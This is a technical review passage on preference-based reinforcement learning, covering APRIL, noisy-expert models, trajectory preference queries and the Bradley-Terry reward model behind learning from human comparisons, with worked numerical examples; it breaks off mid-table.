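score = J(μ) + α · (difference between this run and the most similar run already shown)

The factor α increases after a success with the expert and decreases by a smaller step after a failure, so it takes several failures to cancel one success.

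Akrour and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps improving on an artificial problem called RiverSwim, in which the agent has to get from the leftmost to the rightmost of N positions in a row. A policy assigns "left" or "right" to each position, so the agent advances until it reaches a position assigned "left". The expert prefers whichever run got farther.

Suppose the best run so far reached position 6. To get exactly one position farther, a new policy has to change the instruction that stopped the old one and keep the earlier instructions the same. If the search flips each instruction with probability 1/N, the chance of this is at least 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. For N = 10, that is at least 1 in 27. The new policy has the same utility as the old one, because position 7 still has zero weight, but it is more novel and so gets a higher total. The proof shows that, with a small enough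 α, the system will pick the new policy and show it to the expert.

The proof covers only this problem, where the expert never errs and a single flip is always enough to make progress. A single flip may not be enough in a real maze, which has dead ends.

### One robot in a maze, two robots in an arena

The experiments were all in simulation, and a program supplied the preferences. Preferences generated this way are called synthetic labels. They let the team average over 41 runs of each experiment, but the experiments didn't test what might go wrong with a human judge.

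In the maze, a robot had to get from one end to the other within 2,000 steps; an ideally controlled robot took about 1,000. Its infrared sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked the same. The program ranked runs higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and scored small differences as ties. On average, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations. Without a utility function, the same search had to submit every candidate to the expert and needed 140.

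The team also tried learning the utility as a function of the 121 network weights, to test the argument for behavioural features directly. This version learned very little and was no faster than asking the expert about everything.

In the second experiment, two robots controlled by copies of the same policy had to explore an arena together. The program counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close to each other. The task is hard because most policies send the robots wandering separately, and their sensors barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. To reach the same performance, preference-based learning needed roughly a tenth as many calls to the expert as the search without a utility function.

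Pure novelty search, which ignores preferences and always demonstrates the most unusual policy, did poorly on both tasks. On a toy grid of 16 squares, it found a first solution sooner than preference learning did, after about 20 demonstrations rather than 30. Learning preferences therefore helped only when there were too many behaviours to try them all.

### Choosing the run that is most worth an answer

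The 2011 method uses a single set of weights, although a few dozen rankings leave many others just as plausible. Akrour and colleagues account for this uncertainty in *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) by considering the set W of all weight vectors consistent with every ranking so far. Let u* be the features of the best run so far and u those of a candidate. The candidate divides W into W⁺, the weight vectors under which it beats the best run, and W⁻, the rest. The expert's comparison of the two runs determines which part to keep.

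One could choose the candidate that divides W most evenly, since that makes the answer as informative as possible. But the aim is a good policy, and a fully accurate model of the expert's preferences is not necessary for that. *APRIL* borrows a criterion that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier developed for recommendation systems, the expected utility of selection:

EUS(u) = average, over all w in W, of max(w·u, w·u*)

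This is the expected utility of the run the expert chooses as the better of the two. Suppose W contains only two weight vectors, both equally likely, and the best run so far has utility 5 under each.

| Candidate | Utility under the first | Utility under the second | Average utility | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Bold | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
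| Trivial | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.1 |

The cautious candidate has the highest average. The bold one has the highest expected utility of selection, 7, which is the average of 9 if it turns out well and 5 if it turns out badly, since the expert still has the old run. The trivial candidate divides W just as evenly as the bold one, but the expert's answer would reveal almost nothing of value. The criterion also removes the need for a separate novelty bonus, since a state that no run has visited may have a high weight under some of the vectors in W. It ignores any harm done by a bad demonstration, which is reasonable in a simulator but less so for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

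Computing this exactly would require averaging over a region in a space of perhaps hundreds of dimensions, for each of many candidates. *APRIL* makes two approximations. The first replaces the average of the vectors in W⁺ with the centre of the largest ball that fits inside W⁺. Solving the ranking problem from 2011 yields such a centre. The system adds "the candidate beats the best run" to the list of rankings, solves the problem again and calls the solution w⁺. Adding the opposite ranking instead gives w⁻.

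The second approximation estimates how likely each part is. Let F(w⁺) be the value that the minimisation reaches for w⁺. If the extra ranking fits badly with the earlier ones, only large weights or a lot of slack can accommodate it, so F is large and W⁺ is narrow. The system therefore uses 1/F as a stand-in for probability:

approximate EUS = (1/F(w⁺)) · w⁺·u + (1/F(w⁻)) · w⁻·u*

A policy may behave differently from run to run, so the system averages this value over several runs of the policy. Viappiani and Boutilier had proved that their criterion comes close to choosing the best possible question, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold for the approximation.

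Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag checked the approximation on an artificial problem with a known answer. They hid a target weight vector, generated 1,000 points and had each method search for the best point through comparisons, in spaces of 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. The approximation came close to an estimate that used 10,000 sampled weight vectors and took much more computation. Its advantage over choosing comparisons at random shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

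### Fifteen answers or one demonstration

The team tested *APRIL* against inverse reinforcement learning on two tasks. One was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The policy network had 37 weights, and a program chose the run that reached the top soonest or, if none did, the one that came closest.

The other was a simplified model of cancer treatment. Each month, a policy with 397 weights sets the drug dose based on the patient's tumour size and toxicity. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. The program preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months, which is a debatable way to trade them off.

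On average over 101 runs, inverse reinforcement learning solved the cancer task in its second iteration and Mountain Car in about seven. *APRIL* caught up after about 15 rankings on both. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, had not caught up on either task by the end of the test.

The figure of 15 is not directly comparable with 2 or 7, because inverse reinforcement learning starts with a complete solution from the expert and needs no further answers during its iterations. On these tasks, about 15 yes-or-no answers replaced a demonstration.

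Inverse reinforcement learning did less well on Mountain Car because a run ends when the car reaches the top. The top therefore never appears among the time fractions, and the algorithm has to infer the goal from the states that the car should leave quickly. With features designed by an expert, the algorithm might have needed fewer iterations.

### Experts who make mistakes

The simulated experts in *APRIL* never answered wrongly. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a 2013 workshop paper, that the assumption of error-free answers failed when they trained a real robot. A single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights from W.

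A companion paper from the same year, *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag), presents a version that tolerates errors, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. It gives every weight vector of length 1 a probability and adjusts these probabilities after each answer. Let z = w·(u − u′) be the true difference in utility between two runs. The model of the expert has a threshold δ. If the difference is at least δ, the expert always answers correctly. Below that,

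P(expert prefers u) = ½ + z / (2δ),

so the answer becomes a coin toss as z approaches 0. Nobody knows δ, and the model lets it vary from answer to answer, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M with equal probability. Averaging over δ gives, for z between −M and M,

P(expert prefers u) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + log(M / |z|)).

With M = 1, an expert is right about 92 percent of the time when the difference is 0.5, 67 percent when it is 0.1, and 53 percent when it is 0.01. The system updates a weight vector's probability by multiplying it by the probability of the expert's answer under that vector, so a mistake about two similar runs does little damage. Letting δ vary adds some protection, because with one fixed threshold a single gross error could discredit an otherwise accurate vector. However, varying δ also slows learning from a consistent expert.

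The ideal question would maximise the utility of the best policy the robot could find after receiving the answer. Evaluating even one pair of runs this way requires solving two control problems, so the system maximises the expected utility of selection instead. Akrour and colleagues prove that, under their noise model, this reduces expected utility by at most about M/20. Since the utility is equivalent to a reward per step, the system can use standard reinforcement learning to search for the policy to demonstrate.

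The two workshop papers appear to describe the same test, in which an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera, had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. This was a first step towards docking. After each run of 80 steps, the expert touched the e-puck's front sensors for "better than the best so far" or its back sensors for "worse". One version had a third answer, "neither", which the team added because some pairs of runs were equally bad.

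In all five trials, the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers from the expert. In one trial, the expert mistakenly preferred a run in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The state "nothing in sight" then received the highest weight and the robot's behaviour got worse, but the system recovered after one more answer.

This was a far easier problem than the swarm robots of 2011 were supposed to face. The researchers defined the 16 states by hand from the position of the lights in the camera image, gave the robot a model of how its actions moved it between those states, and acted as the experts themselves.

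### How distrust of the expert produces more errors

With simulated experts, the team could separately vary how error-prone the expert was and how error-prone the system assumed it to be. The task was to reach a corner of a 25-square grid where half of all moves failed. The expert's real reliability had the largest effect on the speed of learning, but the same expert also made more mistakes when the system assumed it was less reliable.

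This happens because a system that expects many errors changes its weights only slightly after each answer. It therefore keeps demonstrating poor runs of similar quality, which are the pairs on which the expert errs most. A system that correctly assumes a reliable expert soon demonstrates runs that are easier to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a good start is important, because bad early runs lead to a bad utility function and then to more bad runs. The finding depends on the simulated expert being designed to make more errors as the differences between runs shrink. It is plausible that people do too, but nobody measured that here.

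Akrour and colleagues had less success on a similar grid with a differently designed expert. Only 75 percent of the 41 trials reached the target behaviour within 60 answers. They attributed this mainly to sampling too few weight vectors. They also suspected the simulated expert, which preferred runs that reached the target early but gave no credit for staying there, so the system had no reason to stop exploring. They concluded that an expert needs to distinguish good from very good as well as bad from very bad.

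*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) applies the approach to more tasks, using the same noise model. It proposes that a computer could write its own program from a handful of yes-or-no judgements.

| Task | Answers needed | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 25 squares | about 30 | 21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 48 |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | 15 | 21 |
| Nao robot, 13 states | 10 | 5 |
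| Nao robot, 20 states | 24 | 5 |

Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. On the grid, the simulated expert was tested with several levels of error. The bicycle result comes from a setting that the paper calls low noise, although it was the noisiest one tested on the grid.

These results reflect the features as much as the method. For the pole, only nine numbers described each run, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of those combinations was close to perfect balance, so the system had to learn little more than to give it the highest weight. The grid took 15 times as many answers because its features recorded the time spent in each square but not which squares were neighbours.

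In the bicycle experiment, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm failed to find a decent controller when optimising the learned utility, and the team had to use CMA-ES instead. So a utility function can rank runs correctly and still be hard to optimise.

*Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) estimates that methods using deep neural networks need more than 500 judgements, orders of magnitude more than the earlier methods that chose their questions actively. Akrour considers 500 unrealistic for many uses. The choice of questions explains part of the difference, but a deep network also has to learn its own features, while the systems of 2013 and 2014 often had fewer than 30 weights to learn.

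### A verdict on the whole run

Whatever the features, the expert's answer applies to the whole run. Suppose a robot wipes a table carefully for a minute and then knocks over a glass. The expert ranks the run below the best so far. Solving the ranking problem then lowers the weights of the states in which this run spent more time than the best one, which may include states of careful wiping. Separating the effect of the wiping from that of the glass requires further comparisons between runs that differ in the wiping but not in the glass.

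Akrour and colleagues raise this problem at the end of *APRIL*, noting that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of only some fragments of it. They suggest treating a long trajectory as a collection of shorter behaviours, a few of which explain the expert's preference, and learning preferences over those behaviours. In *Programming by Feedback* they imagine a robot that could ask, "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?" They left both ideas for future work. By 2013 they also thought that experts were more likely to err when watching whole trajectories, and that short, well-chosen excerpts would make each answer more informative. But the system would need a way to determine where an excerpt should begin.

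## Comparing short runs from the same state: Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli

A simulator can start from any state, so the system can run one policy for a few steps, return to the same state and run another. In 2012, the same year as *APRIL*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli built a method on such pairs in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They define a trajectory preference query as a pair of K-step runs from the same start state, where K is much smaller than the length of the task. The expert says which run is more like the behaviour they want. In their bicycle task, the rider has to stay up for 30,000 steps, and each run in a query lasts 300, a few seconds of riding.

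Both runs start from the same state, so any difference between them comes from the policies or from chance.

### The case against whole trajectories

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's 2011 system described a run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. Wilson and colleagues object that the expert must then express preferences over these fractions and know how well the demonstrated policies perform on average, and that the runs must be long enough for the fractions to be representative. In their own method, the expert judges "trajectory snippets not whole solutions", which they think people would find more intuitive and manageable.

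The complaint about the expert seems overstated, because the fractions were internal to the system and the expert only had to rank the runs. But the point about length is sound. A robot can visit only a few states in ten steps, so fractions computed from such a run are weak evidence of how its policy usually behaves. A system that shows short runs needs another way to learn from the expert's answers.

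### Inferring a policy instead of a reward

Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, even if the expert could neither write it down nor carry it out. The system tries to work out the parameters of that policy. In their experiments, a policy with parameters θ chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θₐ) / (sum over all actions b of exp(φ(s)·θ_b)),

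where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and θₐ is the part of θ that holds the weights for action a. Each action gets a score, and the policy chooses higher-scoring actions more often.

In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) sort methods by whether they use the comparisons to learn a policy, a model of which option the expert would prefer, or a utility function. Akrour's systems learned a utility function and then had to search for a policy that scored well on it. Wilson and colleagues infer the policy directly, so they don't need a reinforcement learning algorithm.

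This also leaves less room for reward exploitation, because the agent isn't trained to maximise a learned score that may overrate some behaviour. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues make a similar case for learning directly from trajectory comparisons in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, arguing that a learned reward model may have errors that the agent can exploit. But a system that infers a target policy aims only to match it, so even a perfect inference would reproduce the expert's way of wiping a table. An agent trained on a reward for a clean table might find a better way than the expert had imagined.

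### From distances to a choice

To connect the hidden policy to the expert's answers, Wilson and colleagues first define a distance between two runs, ξ and ξ′. It adds up, step by step, how far apart the states are and how far apart the actions are:

f(ξ, ξ′) = sum over steps t of ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

The target policy may behave differently each time, so the model uses the average distance between a run and what the target policy would do from the same start state:

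d(ξ, θ) = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) ],

where ξ* is a run of K steps produced by the policy with parameters θ. The expert tends to prefer whichever run has the smaller average distance, with probability

P(expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = Φ( (d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It equals 0.50 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The constant σ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how noisy the expert is. If the two runs are equally far from the target, the expert is equally likely to choose either. As the difference grows, errors become rare but never impossible.

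Take a cart on a straight track. The state is the cart's position, the action is how far it moves in one step, and K is 3. The cart starts at position 0, and the target policy moves it 0.5 to the right at every step.

| Run | Actions | Positions | Distance from the target run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 |

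Run A differs from the target by 0.5 in its last action and by 0.5 in its last position, for a total of 1. Run B differs by 0.5 in its first action and by 0.5 in each of three positions, for a total of 2. The totals differ by 1, so the expert prefers A with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent.

Now suppose that one time in five the target policy goes left for the whole run instead, at the same speed. The distance from that leftward run is 8 for run A and 7 for run B. The average distances are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 for A and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.0 for B. The difference shrinks to 0.6, and the probability of choosing A falls to 73 percent.

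Runs A and B end in the same place, so a person who cared only about where the cart finished would have no preference between them. The model still predicts a preference for A, because A was more like the target along the way. The distance also adds different kinds of quantities, such as an angle and a speed, so whichever has the larger numbers has more effect on the total. Wilson and colleagues say that a more sophisticated measure could easily replace this distance.

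### Working back from the answers to the policy

The system is not given the target policy, so it must infer it from the expert's choices. Suppose there are only two candidates for the cart, "move right" and "stay still", and each starts with a probability of 50 percent. Under "stay still", run A is at a distance of 3.5 from the target and run B at 2.5, so the expert would choose A with a probability of only 16 percent. If the expert does choose A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "move right" to 84 percent. The same answer to the same query a second time would raise it to 97 percent.

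The real system covers every possible setting of the weights. Before any answers, it gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which favours policies with small weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector. The result is called the posterior distribution, and no simple formula describes it. The system also cannot compute it by trying values one by one, because ten values for each of the bicycle policy's 100 weights would make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

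Hybrid Monte Carlo avoids this problem by sampling weight vectors, drawing the more probable ones more often. It works rather like a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. The algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction, follows it for a while, records its position and pushes it again. The slope keeps the ball mostly in the valleys, and its momentum can carry it over a ridge into another valley.

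To find the slope, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the weights would change each average distance d. It simulates several runs of the candidate policy from the query's start state. For each run, it computes which changes to the weights would make the run's actions more likely, then multiplies those changes by the run's distance from the one the expert saw. The results show how to change the weights to make nearby runs more common and distant ones less common.

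From a large sample drawn this way, the system takes the single most probable weight vector as its policy.

### Choosing what to ask

A query consists of a start state and two runs, and a continuous state space has infinitely many of each, so Wilson and colleagues have the designer supply a distribution over start states. It may be uniform within bounds on each variable, or it may exclude states that are useless for teaching, such as those in which the bicycle has already crashed. They then offer two rules for choosing queries.

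Query by disagreement draws a start state from this distribution and two policies from the posterior. It simulates both policies from that state and estimates the average distance between their runs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it shows the expert one run from each. Otherwise it tries another start state. If no distance exceeds the threshold after a set number of tries, it uses the pair with the largest distance. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold where Φ equals 0.95, which is about 1.64 with their noise level. So if one of the two policies were the true target and always behaved the same way, the expert would pick its run at least 95 percent of the time. For the cart, "move right" and "stay still" produce runs 4.5 apart, well above the threshold.

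In practice, the two policies often came from separate peaks of the posterior, which represent competing explanations of the answers so far. The rule also spares the expert from comparing trajectories that look almost the same, which Wilson and colleagues expect to be difficult and error-prone.

Expected belief change generates a set of candidate queries from the posterior and picks the one expected to change the posterior most. For each candidate, it calculates how much the posterior would change for each run the expert might prefer, adding up the absolute changes in probability over all weight vectors. It then averages the two totals, weighting each by the probability of that answer.

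For the cart, the query comparing A with B would move the two candidates' probabilities from 50 percent each to 84 and 16 percent, or to 16 and 84 percent. Either answer changes each probability by 0.34, so the expected total change is 0.68. If both candidates predict the same preference with 84 percent confidence in another query, the answer would leave their probabilities unchanged. The expected change for that query is 0, even though the two runs might look very different.

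Both rules select queries to identify the target policy, whereas Akrour and colleagues chose queries in *APRIL* only to find a good policy. Expected belief change could select a comparison of two bad policies if the answer were informative enough. This becomes less likely as answers accumulate, because the rule draws its candidates from the posterior.

### Results on four tasks

Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal target policy by hand for each of four standard control problems. A program used the target policy to answer the queries. The system received no rewards, but the researchers used each task's ordinary reward to measure how well the inferred policy performed. For comparison, they ran a random strategy that drew a start state from the same distribution and two policies from the prior, so earlier answers did not influence later queries.

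| Task | Goal | Policy weights | K | Gain from choosing queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 | Small |
| Mountain Car | Rock an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | 10 | Large |
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Bicycle | Stay upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 | Small |

The system learned the target policy on all four tasks, even from random queries. On Mountain Car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones.

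The paper gives K for cart-pole as 10 in the text but 20 in the caption to the results, and the number of learning runs averaged in the curves as 20 in the text but 50 in the caption. Neither discrepancy affects which strategy performed best, but the first leaves unclear how much an expert would have to watch on cart-pole.

Random queries did badly on Mountain Car and cart-pole because many different weight vectors produce nearly identical behaviour on these tasks. Wilson and colleagues call a region of such vectors a "plateau". Two policies drawn at random often come from the same plateau, so the expert sees two runs that are hard to tell apart. If the runs differ by only 0.05 in their distance from the target, the simulated expert picks the closer one 52 percent of the time, and that answer gives about a thousandth of a bit of information. Later random queries also tended to resemble earlier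 ones.

On Acrobot, random queries identified the target after only 25 answers, which left little to improve. They also did well on the bicycle, partly because Wilson and colleagues had used their own knowledge to exclude uninformative queries. Most positions of a bicycle lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, so all policies look much alike from there. The researchers therefore started every query close to balance, where good policies are not rare and bad ones soon become easy to recognize. The 300-step runs probably helped too, since they gave the differences time to show.

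Expected belief change had a slight advantage over query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but it took about ten times as long to compute. Their similar results suggest that much of the gain on Mountain Car came from drawing policies from the posterior, which both methods do. A random strategy that also drew from the posterior would have tested this, but the paper does not include one. The tenfold saving on Mountain Car therefore can't be credited to the expected-belief-change rule alone.

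### Fewer questions or less to watch

Responding to this work in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues concede that their long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, but say that their method needs less prior knowledge and fewer answers. They report needing 2 answers on cart-pole, compared with about 15 for Wilson's method, and 15 on the bicycle, compared with about 20. They attribute the bicycle result to learning a utility over trajectories, which had a fifth as many parameters as Wilson's policy.

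The ranking changes if the measure is viewing time. Fifteen cart-pole queries of two 10-step runs each come to 300 steps, or 600 if K was 20. Akrour's 2 answers require three demonstrations of up to 3,000 steps each. On the bicycle, 20 queries come to 12,000 steps, while a single successful demonstration in Akrour's experiment lasts 30,000, though an expert could stop watching once it was clear the bicycle would stay up. The two teams also described the cart-pole with different variables, and programs gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show which kind of question people answer faster or more reliably.

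### What the method takes for granted

The simulator has to start from any state the system selects, including moving ones. A researcher can set a simulated bicycle at a lean of 3 degrees with the handlebars turning, but would struggle to do this with a real one, let alone repeat it exactly. Recording pairs of runs in advance would not remove the need for a simulator, because the inference has to simulate what each candidate policy would do from the start state of every query. The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues avoided this problem. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) describe the same problem across the field, where the methods then available for continuous control needed a known or estimated model of the dynamics, which is often unavailable and hard to learn.

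A sensible distribution of start states is easy to specify for a bicycle described by four numbers. Even so, Akrour and colleagues think that specifying one takes considerable expertise about the problem, and the bicycle results support them, since Wilson and colleagues had to know which positions were hopeless. With many more variables, specifying a sensible distribution may be impossible. Christiano and colleagues point out that in their large state spaces, states drawn at random would not be reachable, and the intended behaviour occupies only a small part of the space. For example, when a robot sees through a camera, nearly every random setting of the pixels is noise.

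The policies also depend on hand-made features. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues reused 20 features from earlier work on the same simulator, and for Mountain Car they used products and powers of position and velocity. The target policies appear to have had the same form as the policies the system could learn, so some weight vector could reproduce each target. The experiments do not show what the system would infer if the expert wanted behavior that no weight vector could produce.

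The most serious gap is that the program giving the answers compared runs using the same distance as the model and made random errors according to the model's response rule, so the system's assumptions about its expert were correct by construction. The experiments show that the inference can recover a target policy when those assumptions hold, but they do not test whether people judge behaviour by its distance from a policy in their heads. Someone who wants a clean table may not care which direction it is wiped in. Under the model, however, an expert whose target policy wipes from left to right could prefer a feeble left-to-right wipe to a thorough one in the other direction.

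Short runs can be hard for a person to judge. The car in Mountain Car has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed, so in a ten-step run that begins at the bottom of the valley, the right policy may only drive away from the goal. The program that answered the queries could judge such a run correctly because it had access to the target policy. A person who judged by progress might well prefer a car that pressed uselessly towards the summit, and would make the same mistake every time. The response rule allows for random errors, which tend to cancel over many answers, but a consistent error would bias the inference towards the wrong policy.

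Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method could extend to complex tasks or work with real human feedback. They nevertheless modelled their way of collecting comparisons closely on it. They kept the short runs but let the two runs in each pair start from different states, and they asked people to compare them.

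## Turning comparisons into a reward for each step

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned a policy directly from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward function, because any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it to learn a policy. But a reward function has to give a number to every step, and the person's answer applies to a whole clip, which in the robot tasks lasted between 15 and 60 steps. By 2017, several other groups had tried to infer rewards for parts of a run from judgements of the whole run.

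### Conversations, control problems and cars

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, applied the idea to dialogue, using data from an earlier project on attentive listening. The designer of a troubleshooting system can reward it for fixing the fault, but a friendly conversation has no such end point. People can rate conversations, but Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) point out in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a strict rater may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6. The team therefore used only the order of the ratings. If a rater gave one conversation a 5 and another a 3, the method learned only that the first was better.

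*Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (Sugiyama, 2016) describes the data. Ten listeners and 37 speakers held 1,259 conversations, and two outsiders rated each one from 1 to 7 by how much they would have felt heard. A program derived 149,515 pairwise comparisons from the ratings of 700 conversations, so nobody compared two conversations directly. Each sentence had one of 32 labels, such as greeting, question or sympathy. The reward assigned a number to each of the 1,024 possible transitions from one label to the next, such as from a greeting to a self-disclosure.

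The method scored a conversation by adding up the action values Q(s, a) of the listener's turns, calculating each value by looking two steps ahead. When it ranked a pair of conversations in the wrong order, it adjusted the rewards to raise the score of the better one and lower that of the worse one.

When the method was trained on one rater's scores and tested on the other's, its scores had a correlation of 0.200 with the second rater's. The two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.211, so Sugiyama suggests that the method could stand in for a human evaluator. But that level of agreement is easy to match because the raters hardly agreed. On conversations where their ratings differed by at most one point, the raters' correlation was 0.817 and the method's was 0.363. The tests used recorded conversations, so they also don't show whether people would have enjoyed talking to the resulting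 system.

Wirth and colleagues learned from comparisons of runs in four simulated control problems, with a program answering from the true reward. As in the method of El Asri and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). If ψ is the discounted total of a run's features, each comparison says that

w · ( ψ(better run) − ψ(worse run) ) > 0.

The system can calculate ψ from a recording, so it needs no model of how the environment works. Many weights may satisfy all the comparisons, so the method also favours large differences between the runs, but only slightly. With n comparisons, each one multiplies the probability of w by

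((n − 1)/n) · (1 if w gets the order right, otherwise 0) + (1/n) · 1/(1 + exp(−m d)),

where d is the difference on the left of the inequality and m sets the steepness of the curve. With 20 comparisons, an answer that w reproduces contributes a factor between 0.975 and 1, and an answer that w contradicts contributes at most 0.025. Getting one more answer right is therefore always worth more than widening the differences.

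A simpler version, which solves a linear programme, performed well on all four tasks. It took less than a tenth of a second, while sampling from this distribution took 80 to 150 seconds. On Acrobot it reached a median score of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier method (scores closer to zero are better). The program that answered the comparisons made no errors, and Wirth and colleagues left noisy answers for future work.

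Their system also shows why a reward for each step is useful. After every refit, it recalculated the reward of all the steps it had recorded and learned new action values from them, which it could not have done with a score for complete runs only.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied comparisons to autonomous driving. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and they add that it is also difficult to assign a numerical reward to an action or trajectory. Their system maintains a weighted set of possible reward functions and constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the largest volume of that set. They prove a limit on the number of rounds this takes. In their driving experiments, the system reached the desired reward faster than methods without question selection or without newly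 constructed trajectories. They then ran a study with real users.

### From summed rewards to a probability

Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network as the reward model. Given an observation o and an action a, it outputs a predicted reward r̂(o, a). Adding up the predictions for every step of a clip gives the clip's total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The model then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

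P = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

P = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)) ),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Take two clips of three steps. The predicted rewards are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the first, for a total of 2, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, P is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability.

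The formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Here the strength of a clip is exp(R). The choice rule of Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard extends the idea to any number of options. Christiano and colleagues also compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. In the common logistic version of Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to a lead of about 174 points. The formula's curve has much the same shape as the one Wilson and colleagues took from the normal distribution.

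To train the network, Christiano and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy between its predictions and the person's answers. For a single comparison this is

loss = −μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P),

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and the other way round if they chose the second. With P at 0.731, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons. Because r̂ is the only unknown in the formula, fitting the answers means finding rewards for single steps, although nobody ever gave an answer about a single step.

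Two simplifications affect what the network can learn. The first is that the formula does not discount rewards, so it assumes a person is indifferent to when something happens within a clip. The agent in the robot tasks does discount, with γ at 0.995, so a reward at the last step of a 60-step clip counts for about 74 percent as much as the same reward at the first. Christiano and colleagues say it would also be reasonable to include discounting in the formula or to infer the person's own discount rate. The second simplification is that the predicted reward depends only on the current observation and action, or on the last four images in the Atari games. If the current observation shows a clean table with a napkin on it, the network cannot determine whether there are crumbs underneath. For tasks where earlier observations matter, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which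 can carry information forward from them.

### Ties, "can't tell" and random answers

The people giving feedback could choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". They were instructed to choose "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

A tie sets μ₁ and μ₂ to one half each. The loss is then lowest when P is one half, so a tie pulls the two totals together. If the totals are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.81, and it falls to 0.69 as they become equal. A tie is informative because it trains the network to give the same total to two clips that may look quite different. But if every answer were a tie, a constant reward would fit them perfectly. When a program gave the answers, ties were fairly common in Atari games with rare rewards, because neither clip included any scoring, but they never made up a large majority.

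When a person answers "can't tell", the system drops the comparison from the data. In the pendulum task, one could expect many ties between pendulums that had fallen over and many "can't tell" answers when one was off the screen. Treating the off-screen cases as ties would have trained the network to rate an unseen pendulum as equal to whatever was in the other clip.

The logistic formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better. Christiano and colleagues think this is wrong, because people have some constant chance of error that does not go away however obvious the answer is. (The contractors could answer with the arrow keys, so one slip of a finger was enough.) They therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random, half of them going each way:

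P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

P′ always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The table gives both probabilities, and the loss when the person chooses the clip with the lower total.

| Difference in totals | P | P′ | Loss from a contrary answer, using P | Loss from a contrary answer, using P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
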